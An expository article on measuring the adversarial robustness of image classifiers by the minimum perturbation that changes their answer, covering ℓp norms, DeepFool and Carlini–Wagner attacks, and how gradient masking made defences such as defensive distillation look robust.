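# Measuring adversarial robustness by the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's answer

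## What the minimum adversarial distance is and why it is used

The minimum adversarial distance of an input is the size of the smallest change to that input that makes a classifier answer wrongly. It is one of the standard measures of adversarial robustness, which is how well a machine-learning model keeps answering correctly when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Most work on it concerns image classifiers. The distance is hard to compute, and for most large networks nobody knows the true value for even a single image. Researchers usually report a number that may be too large if it comes from an attack, or too small if it comes from a proof.

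A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. An image classifier receives a picture as a list of d numbers, one per pixel for greyscale or three per pixel for colour, usually on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for full brightness. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used in much of this research, has ten labels and images of 28 × 28 grey pixels, so d is 784. A neural network computes a score for each label, called a logit before any conversion into probabilities. The network's answer is the label with the highest logit.

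In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that a well-known image network labelled correctly and added changes too faint to see. The network then labelled the altered pictures "ostrich". They named such pictures adversarial examples, a term that now covers any input altered within stated limits so that a classifier gives a wrong answer. Those limits are called the perturbation model, which defines the allowed changes and how to measure their size.

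### Four measures of size

Write δ for the list of differences between the altered input and the original. Four measures of its size dominate the literature:

- ℓ0 counts the entries that changed at all.
- ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes.
- ℓ2 is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change.

Which of two changes is smaller can depend on the norm. Brightening one pixel of an MNIST image by 0.5 has size 1 in ℓ0 and 0.5 in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Brightening all 784 pixels by 0.01 has size 784 in ℓ0, 7.84 in ℓ1, 0.28 in ℓ2 and 0.01 in ℓ∞. The one-pixel change is therefore smaller in ℓ0 and ℓ1 but larger in ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

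All four go by the name ℓp norms, though ℓ0 is a norm only by courtesy (doubling every change leaves the count where it was). For the other three, a chain of inequalities holds for any change to d numbers:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_1 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_2 \le d\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) explains that a model that withstands every change of ℓ∞ size up to ε also withstands every change of ℓ2 or ℓ1 size up to ε, because those changes also have an ℓ∞ size of at most ε. The converse does not hold, and the gap is large in high dimensions. On MNIST, a change of ℓ∞ size 0.1 can have an ℓ2 size as large as 2.8. A distance can therefore be interpreted only if its norm is known, since a limit of 0.3 in ℓ∞ allows much larger changes than a limit of 0.3 in ℓ2.

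### The definition

Let f_c(x) be the logit for label c on input x, and let y be the true label. The minimum adversarial distance is the solution of an optimisation problem, which Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, state in what is now the usual form:

$$d_p(x,y)=\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta)\neq y, \qquad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d$$

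The minimum adversarial distance of an image x is the size of the smallest change δ that makes the network rank any wrong label first while keeping x + δ a valid image. If the network already misclassifies x, then δ = 0 qualifies and the distance is zero.

The last condition keeps every pixel between black and full brightness. Dropping it could lower the distance but never raise it, because doing so allows more changes. Those extra changes would produce pixel values that no image file can store.

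The problem as written is untargeted, meaning any wrong label will do. A targeted version fixes one wrong label t in advance and seeks the smallest change that makes the network output t. (*Wild Patterns* (2017), a ten-year history of the field, calls the two versions "error-generic" and "error-specific".) The untargeted distance is the smallest of the targeted distances over all wrong labels, so a targeted figure always makes the model look at least as robust. The gap can be wide. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) reports attacks on a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The median ℓ2 size of the perturbation was 0.61 when any error counted and 1.03 when the attack had to reach a prescribed label.

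Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, count a tie between the true label and another label as an error. Without this convention, a continuous model has no smallest perturbation that changes its answer, because for any perturbation that works, a slightly smaller one also works. The convention almost never affects the reported number, although the example below contains an exception.

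### The linear case

For a linear classifier with two labels, the smallest perturbation that changes the answer can be calculated exactly with a formula. The classifier computes a score w·x + b, where x is the input, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. It answers one label when the score is positive and the other when the score is negative. The points where the score is zero form the decision boundary, which is a straight line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more.

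To reach the boundary, a change δ has to cancel the score, so w·δ must equal −(w·x + b). Hölder's inequality limits how far a change of given size can move the score:

$$|w\cdot\delta|\le\|w\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1$$

Some δ always attains this limit. Rearranging gives the distance:

$$d_p(x)=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_q}$$

The ℓq norm is the dual of the ℓp norm. ℓ2 is its own dual, while ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other. So measuring the change in ℓ∞ means dividing by the ℓ1 norm of the weights.

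Take w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (1, 0.5), with no limit on the range of the entries. The score is 3 + 2 = 5.

| Size of change in | Dual norm of w | Distance | Smallest change | Altered input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 5/5 = 1 | (−0.6, −0.8) | (0.4, −0.3) |
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 | (−0.71, −0.71) | (0.29, −0.21) |
| ℓ1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | 5/4 = 1.25 | (0, −1.25) | (1, −0.75) |

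In ℓ2 the smallest change is along w, perpendicular to the boundary. In ℓ∞ both entries change by the same amount, because once one entry has changed by 0.71, changing the other by as much doesn't increase the distance. In ℓ1 the whole change goes to the entry with the largest weight, which moves the score most per unit of change. The formula does not cover ℓ0, but if the entries have no range limit, the ℓ0 distance is 1, because a large enough change to any one entry with a non-zero weight reaches the boundary.

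All three altered inputs have a negative second entry, so none would be legal if the entries were pixels. Within the unit square, the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ falls to zero only at the corner (0, 0), so the smallest legal change is (−1, −0.5), with size 1.12 in ℓ2, 1 in ℓ∞, 1.5 in ℓ1 and 2 in ℓ0. The convention about ties matters here because the score at the corner is exactly zero. If a tie does not count as an error, no legal change works.

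The dual norm also gives one reason why tiny changes to an image can change a classifier's answer. Suppose 784 pixels each have a weight of magnitude 1 and the score is 5. Ignoring the pixel range, the ℓ∞ distance is 5/784, or about 0.006, which is less than two steps on a 255-step grey scale. The ℓ1 distance is still 5, because no single pixel has much effect on the score. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers also have this weakness, which had often been treated as a fault of deep networks in particular.

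With more than two labels, a linear classifier has a boundary between the true label y and each other label k, at distance |f_k(x) − f_y(x)| / ‖w_k − w_y‖_q. The minimum adversarial distance is the smallest of these distances. The nearest boundary does not always belong to the label with the second-highest logit, because a lower logit may rise faster relative to y's logit as the input changes.

For a two-label linear classifier, the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances to the boundary stand in the same ratio at every input, but this need not hold when the boundary is curved. Göpfert and colleagues construct a counterexample with a parabola as the boundary. They place points that all lie at ℓ2 distance 1 from the curve but at varying ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances, so the points are equally robust in ℓ2 but not in the other two norms.

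### Where the measure came from

The original setting was spam and malware filtering. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, work dating from 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked classifiers with curved boundaries, whereas earlier studies had handled only linear classifiers and certain convex ones. Their algorithm fixes a maximum distance d_max and uses gradient descent to search within it for the input that the classifier mislabels most confidently. They chose this over searching for the smallest change because an input that only just crosses the boundary stops working as soon as the defender slightly changes the decision threshold.

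Biggio and colleagues' main experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, each represented by counts of about a hundred keywords. Removing content tends to corrupt a PDF, so the simulated attacker could only add keywords, and d_max was the number added. They held the false alarm rate at 0.5% and plotted the share of malicious files that evaded detection for each d_max from 0 to 50. Against a linear classifier, 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough. The plot is an early robustness curve, although they made it without computing minimum distances. Against neural networks, the search initially stalled because the gradient was nearly flat over large regions, which made the networks look much more robust than they were (later researchers called this gradient masking). Adding a term that pulled the search towards typical harmless files got it moving again.

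The minimum-distance problem itself, in targeted form and with the pixel range included, appears in the paper by Szegedy and colleagues. They regarded the exact solution as out of reach and minimised a substitute:

$$c\,\|r\|+\text{loss}(x+r,\,t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x+r\in[0,1]^d$$

Here r is the change, t is the target label, and the loss is small when the network outputs t. The constant c sets how much the size of the change counts relative to missing the target. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) restates the procedure as a line search for the value of c that yields the closest adversarial example. This would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, but it gives an approximation for neural networks because their loss is not convex.

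They then averaged the results over many digits and reported each model's "average minimum distortion", the root-mean-square change per pixel. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units scored 0.058, which multiplied by √784 = 28 gives an average ℓ2 distance of about 1.6. A lightly regularised linear classifier scored 0.062, and an extremely regularised one scored 0.14. That most regularised classifier had the largest distance of the six models but a test error of 20%, against 1.64% for the network, so the distance did not track ordinary accuracy. It did not track resistance to random noise either, because it is measured in the worst direction, and random noise rarely points that way. Noise with standard deviation 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, although purpose-built changes little more than half that size made it misclassify every image.

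Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, took the distance as their very definition of a classifier's robustness at a point, and supplied a fast way to estimate it. The idea is to apply the linear formula over and over:

1. At the current point, replace each logit by its linear approximation, using the gradient.
2. Compute the distance to each rival label's approximate boundary and pick the nearest.
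3. Move onto that boundary by the closed formula.
4. Stop if the label has changed; otherwise go back to the first step.

At the end, the algorithm increases the total perturbation by 2% so that the input crosses the boundary instead of landing on it. For other ℓp norms with p ≥ 1, it uses the dual norm, as in the linear case.

The search can stop at a boundary point that is not the nearest one. For example, if f(x) = x₁² − x₂, the boundary is the parabola x₂ = x₁². At the starting point (0, 1), f is −1 and the gradient is (0, −1), so the linear formula moves the point straight down to (0, 0). The search ends there because (0, 0) is on the boundary, at distance 1 from the start. But the nearest boundary points are (±0.71, 0.5), at distance 0.87. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that the procedure is greedy and is not guaranteed to reach the minimum.

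To compare models they divided each change by the length of the image and took the average:

$$\hat\rho_{\text{adv}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\frac{\|\hat r(x)\|_2}{\|x\|_2}$$

Their table compares DeepFool with the penalty method of 2013 and the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same magnitude in a single step. The last row is for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

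| Network and images | DeepFool | Penalty method | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | – | 0.047 |

On ImageNet, a perturbation with about 0.2% of the image's norm was enough on average. DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per digit on LeNet, against more than four seconds for the penalty method. The comparison with fast gradient sign is somewhat favourable to DeepFool, because fast gradient sign used one step size for all images (the smallest that caused errors on 90% of them), whereas the other two methods searched image by image. DeepFool also measures the distance to a change in the network's own answer, right or wrong, while the definition above uses the true label. This difference matters for weak models. GoogLeNet mislabelled 31.3% of the unperturbed test images,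 and these enter DeepFool's average with positive distances, where the definition with true labels would give them zero.

The same paper applied the measure to adversarial training, a defence that trains a model on adversarial examples generated against it during training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes adversarial training as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the allowed change to each training input that most raises the loss, and the outer problem is to adjust the model to lower that loss.

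Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained networks with just five extra passes over perturbed training images. Training on DeepFool's examples raised the estimated minimum distances of their MNIST networks by 50%. They also retrained the CIFAR-10 network on fast-gradient-sign examples and tracked its robustness with both DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method. The fast-gradient-sign estimates exaggerated the effect of the retraining and missed a loss of robustness after the first pass, so a poor estimate of the minimum can get even the direction of a change in robustness wrong.

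### One list of distances, many summaries

Suppose five test images have minimum distances 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5. The first distance is 0 because the model misclassifies that image without any perturbation. The median distance is 0.4 and the mean is 0.6. The budget ε is the largest perturbation an evaluation allows. At ε = 0.5, robust accuracy is 40%, because two of the five images have distances above 0.5.

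Repeating that last count for every ε gives the robustness curve:

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\text{share of inputs with } d_p(x,y)>\varepsilon$$

In the example, the curve starts at 80%, which is the ordinary accuracy, and drops to 60% at 0.2, 40% at 0.4, 20% at 0.9 and zero at 1.5. Drawing it requires no further attacks because, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains, one can sort the distances and sweep a threshold across them. Some authors, including Göpfert and colleagues, plot error instead of accuracy, so their curves rise rather than fall.

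Both single-number summaries can be read from the curve. The median is the budget at which robust accuracy first falls to 50% or below, and the mean is the area under the curve, which here is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.6. If the last distance were 15 instead of 1.5, the mean would rise to 3.3 but the median would not change. Pintor and colleagues record a distance of infinity when the search finds nothing. A single such failure makes the mean infinite, while the median stays finite as long as failures make up less than half the sample.

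### The case for the measure

The usual alternative is to choose one perturbation budget and report robust accuracy there. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that twelve gave results at a single budget. Certain values had become customary, such as 0.1 and 0.3 for ℓ∞ on MNIST, but Risse et al. knew of no stated reasons for them. The choice of budget can change which of two models appears more robust, because their curves of robust accuracy against budget can cross.

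With a list of minimum distances, the perturbation budget ε can be chosen after the attack has been run. The same list can be used for a budget of 0.1 or 0.3. Croce and Hein stress this advantage over fixed-budget attacks, which need a new run for every value of ε.

Geometrically, the distance is how far the input lies from the nearest point where the model goes wrong. The curve therefore shows how the data lie around the decision boundary, which can reveal patterns that testing at a single budget would miss. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for two networks trained for robustness at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, one for MNIST and one for pictures of clothing. Both curves changed slope near 0.1. They cautiously interpreted this as a possible sign of overfitting, in which training pushes the boundary just past the budget that evaluators will test and not much further.

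The minimum distance does not determine how large a change can be and still count as small. A median of 0.4 is neither good nor bad until somebody decides which changes matter, and Göpfert and colleagues point out that what people notice depends on the picture, which no norm can reflect. The idea also stops working once a change is large enough to make the classifier's new answer correct. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues magnified the changes that turned a "1" into a "7" for the network and concluded that such changes can really alter the digit. The minimum distance also describes the model better than it describes an attacker's likely behaviour because, as Biggio and colleagues object, a real attacker who can make larger changes would rather be well past the boundary than barely over it.

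### Upper and lower bounds

Every successful attack gives an upper bound on an image's minimum adversarial distance. If an attack finds a perturbation of size 0.7 that changes the classifier's answer, the minimum distance is at most 0.7, and anyone can check this by running the classifier on the altered image. A failed attack gives no bound, because there may be a small perturbation that works but that the attack did not find.

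The overestimate can be very large. Croce and Hein warned that existing attacks sometimes greatly overestimated the true distance, and their own attack later did so too. On the same robust MNIST network, Pintor and colleagues obtained a median ℓ1 distance of 109.4 with Croce and Hein's attack and 1.96 with their own. Newer minimum-norm attacks have continued to lower such estimates, which can only fall as better attacks are found.

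A proof works from the other side. If a mathematical argument rules out every working change up to size 0.2, the distance is at least 0.2. This proven lower bound is the certified radius of the input. Applied to the five images from before, with invented but possible results for the attack and the proof, the two kinds of bound look like this:

| Image | Proof guarantees | True distance | Attack finds |
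|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| E | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Robust accuracy at 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 60% |

In practice, the values in the middle column are unknown. An attack is enough to demonstrate a weakness. But a claim that no change up to 0.5 causes an error covers every allowed change, including those that no algorithm has tried, so only the lower bound can support it. Relying on the attack in the table would lead to the wrong conclusion that image C is safe at 0.5.

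Simple lower bounds on the minimum adversarial distance are very loose. One can be derived from the Lipschitz bounds that Szegedy and colleagues computed for each layer of an image network. A layer's Lipschitz bound limits how much its output can change, in ℓ2 size, relative to a change in its input. Multiplying the bounds of successive layers gives a bound L for the whole network. An input change of size s can then shrink the gap between two logits by at most √2·L·s, so no change smaller than the gap divided by √2·L can alter the answer. The eight layer bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000, even without the normalisation layers. With a gap of 10 between the top two logits, the guaranteed distance would be about nine millionths. Szegedy and colleagues noted that small Lipschitz bounds would rule out adversarial examples, but large ones do not show that any exist.

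When an upper and a lower bound on the distance are equal, they give its exact value. Some algorithms can make the bounds equal for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero. But the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows moderately with the size of the network, and Croce and Hein consider the computation impractical for large, normally trained networks.

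## Defensive distillation and the attack that overturned its result

Defensive distillation is the best-known case of a poor attack making a model look robust. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed this training method as a protection against adversarial examples in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They measured an increase of about nine times in the average minimum distance of a digit classifier. Within a year, better attacks had removed nearly all of that gain.

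### Training at high temperature

The last step of most classifiers is the softmax, which turns the logits into positive outputs that sum to 1. Defensive distillation uses a version with an extra constant T, the temperature:

$$p_i(x)=\frac{e^{f_i(x)/T}}{\sum_l e^{f_l(x)/T}}$$

Here f_i(x) is the logit for label i, and T = 1 gives the ordinary softmax. Raising the temperature T evens out the outputs, so with ten labels they all approach 1/10. The label with the highest logit still gets the highest probability at any temperature, so changing T on a trained network changes neither its answers nor its minimum adversarial distances.

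The method has four steps:

1. Train a network on the correct labels with T set high, for example to 20 or 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record its outputs at the same T. These "soft labels" might give a badly written 7 a value of 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at the same T.
4. Use the second network with T set back to 1.

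Engineers already used distillation to compress a large network into a smaller one. Papernot and colleagues kept the network the same size and hoped that soft labels would keep the second network from overfitting its training images. At T = 20, accuracy fell slightly on MNIST, from 99.51% to 99.05%, and rose slightly on CIFAR-10, from 80.95% to 81.39%.

They measured robustness as the average ℓ0 distance to a change in the network's answer, expressed as a share of the input features. They estimated this distance with a saliency-map attack, which computes how strongly each output responds to each feature, sets the features that most favour a chosen wrong label to a fixed high value, and repeats. It stops searching after altering more than 112 features.

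On MNIST, this attack produced the target label in 95.89% of attempts against the ordinary network and 0.45% against a network distilled at T = 100. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 87.89% and 5.11%. The average minimum distance rose from 1.55% to 14.08% of the features on MNIST and from 0.39% to 2.57% on CIFAR-10.

The MNIST figure probably reflects the search's cut-off more than the position of the decision boundary. Of MNIST's 784 pixels, 14.08% is about 110, almost exactly the limit at which the search stops. Few searches succeeded, and Papernot and colleagues do not say how they counted the failed ones.

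### Why the attack failed

The theoretical case for distillation rested on the derivative of the softmax outputs with respect to an input entry x_j:

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_j}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{l}p_i\,p_l\left(\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_j}-\frac{\partial f_l}{\partial x_j}\right)$$

With fixed logits, a higher T makes this derivative smaller, which suggests a smoother model, but training at a higher T changes the logits. The softmax divides them by T during training, so the network has to learn logits about T times larger than usual to produce confident outputs. At test time T is 1, but the logits are still large. The softmax then saturates, with one output so close to 1 and the rest so close to 0 that 32-bit arithmetic usually rounds them to exactly 1 and 0.

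The sum in the formula is then zero. The term with l = i is always zero, and every other term contains the product of two different labels' outputs, at least one of which is now zero. An attack that follows this gradient has no direction to move in.

A made-up example with two labels and one relevant pixel shows the effect. In the ordinary network, the true label's logit is 4 higher than the other label's, and each unit of extra brightness reduces the gap by 8. Distillation at T = 100 multiplies both numbers by 100.

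| | Ordinary network | Distilled, T = 1 | Distilled, logits divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of the true label | 4 | 400 | 4 |
| Fall in lead per unit of brightness | 8 | 800 | 8 |
| Change that removes the lead | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Softmax output for the wrong label | 0.018 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ | 0.018 |
| Gradient of that output | 0.14 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷¹ | 0.14 |

The distance is 0.5 throughout, but the computer stores the gradient in the middle column as zero because the smallest positive number the 32-bit format can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵.

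Real networks behaved the same way. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that the absolute values of an image's logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary MNIST network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. The original paper had reported that after distillation at T = 100, 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had an average gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰, compared with 8 before. Papernot and colleagues took this warning sign as evidence of smoothness, and wrote that it was unclear how an attacker who knew about the distillation could use that knowledge.

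Carlini and Wagner adapted the saliency-map attack to distilled networks mainly by dividing the logits by T before the softmax, which restores the gradient. They also slightly changed the rule for picking pixels. The modified attack then reached its chosen label on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and needed 45 pixels, so the distilled network seemed, if anything, slightly easier to fool. They call the comparison not entirely fair, since they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

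Taking gradients from the logits instead of the softmax output, as the saliency-map attack originally did, avoids the rounding but still fails, because the attack then gives all logit changes equal weight. It will reject a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 if the same pixel raises another label's logit by 15, even when that label has no chance of winning. Larger logits make this problem worse.

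Also in July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also withstood the fast gradient sign method. Zero gradients only partly explain this result, because dividing the logits by T did not make the method work. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner's longer paper of August 2016, does not establish why.

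### The Carlini and Wagner attack

The longer paper introduced three minimum-norm attacks, for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The ℓ2 version is the basic one. Like the penalty method of 2013, it adds the size of the change to a term that is small when the network outputs the target label t:

$$\min_{w}\ \|x'-x\|_2^2+c\cdot g(x'),\qquad x'=\tfrac12(\tanh w+1)$$

$$g(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}f_i(x')-f_t(x'),\,-\kappa\Big)$$

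The function g is the amount by which the largest logit among the other classes exceeds the target class's logit. With κ = 0, the setting used to measure distances, g falls to zero when the target's logit equals the largest of the others, and from then on only the size of the change matters. A larger κ requires the classifier to be more confident in its wrong answer.

Because g uses logits, a saturated softmax cannot flatten it. Using logits also helps on ordinary networks, where the gradient of a loss on the softmax outputs averaged about a millionth at the original image and about a half at the nearest adversarial example. Any c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large near the end, where the loss far outweighs the size of the change. Logits change almost linearly along the same path, so one value of c can work throughout. In a test with random target labels on an ordinary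 MNIST network, the attack succeeded on every image with g, but on only 44% when it computed the same difference from softmax outputs.

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixels of x′ lie between 0 and 1 for any w, so the search can run without limits on w. Clipping the pixels instead can leave an entry stuck beyond the edge of the range, where its gradient is zero.

The weight c must be large enough for the search to reach the target label rather than stay near the original image, but too large a value changes the image more than necessary. The attack uses a binary search to find the smallest c that works, with 20 rounds of up to 10,000 gradient steps each in the main tests. It can also start from several random points near the image, since a single descent may end in a local minimum.

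Gradient descent handles the ℓ0 and ℓ∞ norms poorly, so the other two attacks work around them. The ℓ0 attack runs the ℓ2 attack, freezes the pixel that contributed least, and repeats until the ℓ2 attack fails. The ℓ∞ attack penalises every entry that has changed by more than a threshold, and lowers the threshold by a tenth each time all the changes fall below it.

All three attacks succeeded on every image, against both distilled and undistilled networks. The mean distances below are for attacks targeting a randomly chosen wrong label, with distillation at T = 100.

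| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. This conclusion is fair for MNIST but a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ estimates rose by about 80%, though from a very small starting point. An ℓ2 change of 0.60 spread evenly over the 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 image is less than three steps per entry on a 255-step scale.

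The closest comparison with the original claim is the ℓ0 distance on MNIST for whichever wrong label is easiest to reach. The saliency-map attack had put the effect of distillation at a rise from about 12 pixels to 110. The new attack found a rise from 8.5 to 10. (The perturbation models differ slightly, because the saliency-map attack could only set pixels to full brightness.)

As the distillation temperature T rose from 1 to 100, the saliency-map attack's success rate fell sharply, but the mean ℓ2 distance found by the new attack had almost no correlation with T (−0.05).

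Every distance that comes from an attack is a sum:

$$\text{measured distance}=\text{true distance}+\text{excess left by the search}$$

A defence can increase either the true smallest distance or the attack's excess over it, and we cannot tell from the measured distance alone which one grew. The excess can easily be the larger of the two. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool gave a mean ℓ2 distance of 0.85, and the new attack gave 0.17 for the easiest label. Changing the attack cut the estimate fivefold, while distilling the network only doubled the new attack's figure, to 0.36. Only an exact computation can show how much excess remains in the new attack's figures.

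### Gradient masking

Defensive distillation is an example of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to an attacker even though inputs it misclassifies remain nearby. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term *gradient masking* and showed that an attacker can get around it by attacking a substitute model with usable gradients, then trying the resulting inputs on the protected model. This often works because adversarial examples tend to transfer between models. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) concludes that such transfer attacks can evade any defence that hampers the search for adversarial examples without correcting the model's errors.

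Adversarial examples also transferred to distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner made examples on an ordinary MNIST network and raised κ until that network misclassified them with high confidence. At κ = 40, practically all of them fooled a distilled network. Transfer between two ordinary networks needed only κ = 20, so distillation made transfer somewhat harder.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reached the same conclusion with an attack that uses only the model's final answers and no gradients. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) proposes a revised version of the defence and acknowledges that attackers can evade the original. Masking can also distort lower-bound estimates that rely on gradients.

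The problem turned out to be common. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference, ICLR 2018. The developers of each defence had claimed, without a proof, that it resisted an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of the nine depended on masked gradients. The paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

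Athalye and colleagues sort the causes into three groups and give a remedy for each:

- Some defences contain a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding. The attack runs the defence unchanged to get its answer, but uses a smooth approximation of that step to compute the gradient.
- Randomised defences give a different gradient each time. The attack averages the gradient over many random draws.
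- Some defences first "clean" the image with a long chain of computations, through which gradients vanish or explode. The attack can search only among images that the cleaning step would leave alone, which removes the need to differentiate through it.

PixelDefend cleans images with a generative model. The new attack reduced its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the claimed 46% to 9% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. For a defence that randomly resizes and pads ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible.

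Masking can also make a less robust model score higher than a more robust one. Thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, was reported to have 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when combined with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, while adversarial training without the encoding kept just under 50%, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust.

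These were adaptive attacks. An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is fully specified, uses everything known about the defence, and stays within the stated perturbation model. Athalye and colleagues think anyone proposing a defence must attempt such an attack on it.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Six years later, a more sophisticated defence failed in a similar way. "Ensemble everything everywhere" feeds a network several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions and collects predictions from several of its layers. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions so that no single layer or label can dominate. The defence had withstood AutoAttack, a standard package of fixed-budget attacks. Its gradients also looked meaningful to people, since attacks aimed at "cat" drew cat-like features. Many robust models have this property, so it seemed to be evidence against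 gradient masking.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its designers' code and attacked 100 test images at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
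| Ordinary gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| … run on a copy without CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| … with gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| … with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest drop in accuracy on CIFAR-100 came from using a simple attack with many steps. On CIFAR-10, the largest drops came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average during the attack and from the final round of tuning. Taking the better of two adaptive attacks for each image reduced accuracy to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. AutoAttack's result for CIFAR-10 had implied that the median image was more than 8/255 from an error, but the adaptive attacks show that about nine in ten images are within that distance of one.

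The re-evaluation had an error in the opposite direction, which made the defence look even weaker than it was. An earlier version of the report ran its attack in several stages and checked each stage's change against the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the perturbations could grow to ten times the budget. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug. An attack gives a valid upper bound only if the final perturbation is measured correctly. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images and measure them with a separate program.

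### Cases from 2025 and 2026

The effect that made distillation appear to work can also occur in undefended networks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked networks that classify marks on scanned ballots. After normal training, these models often gave one label an output of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0. Floating-point rounding then produced zero gradients, so standard attacks made the models look more robust than they were. As in 2016, a modified loss based on logits avoided the problem.

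*Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, still lists gradient masking as an open problem and describes two further sources of it. One is TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, which can mask gradients under some training settings. The other is purification with diffusion models, where a generative model cleans the image before classification and standard software miscalculates the gradient through that model. Privacy research shows a related pattern. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examines defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training data, and finds that attackers can recover substantially more of the data by making simple adaptive changes to their attacks.

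Some defences keep most of their measured robustness under adaptive attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and decompress an image before classifying it. One, based on a compression model called Hyperprior, lost its robust accuracy once the attacks worked around its masked gradients. Two others, built to produce realistic-looking images, lost only a little. For one of these two, attacks using the true gradient were the most effective or close to it, which suggests that the gradient was informative and the robustness at least partly real.

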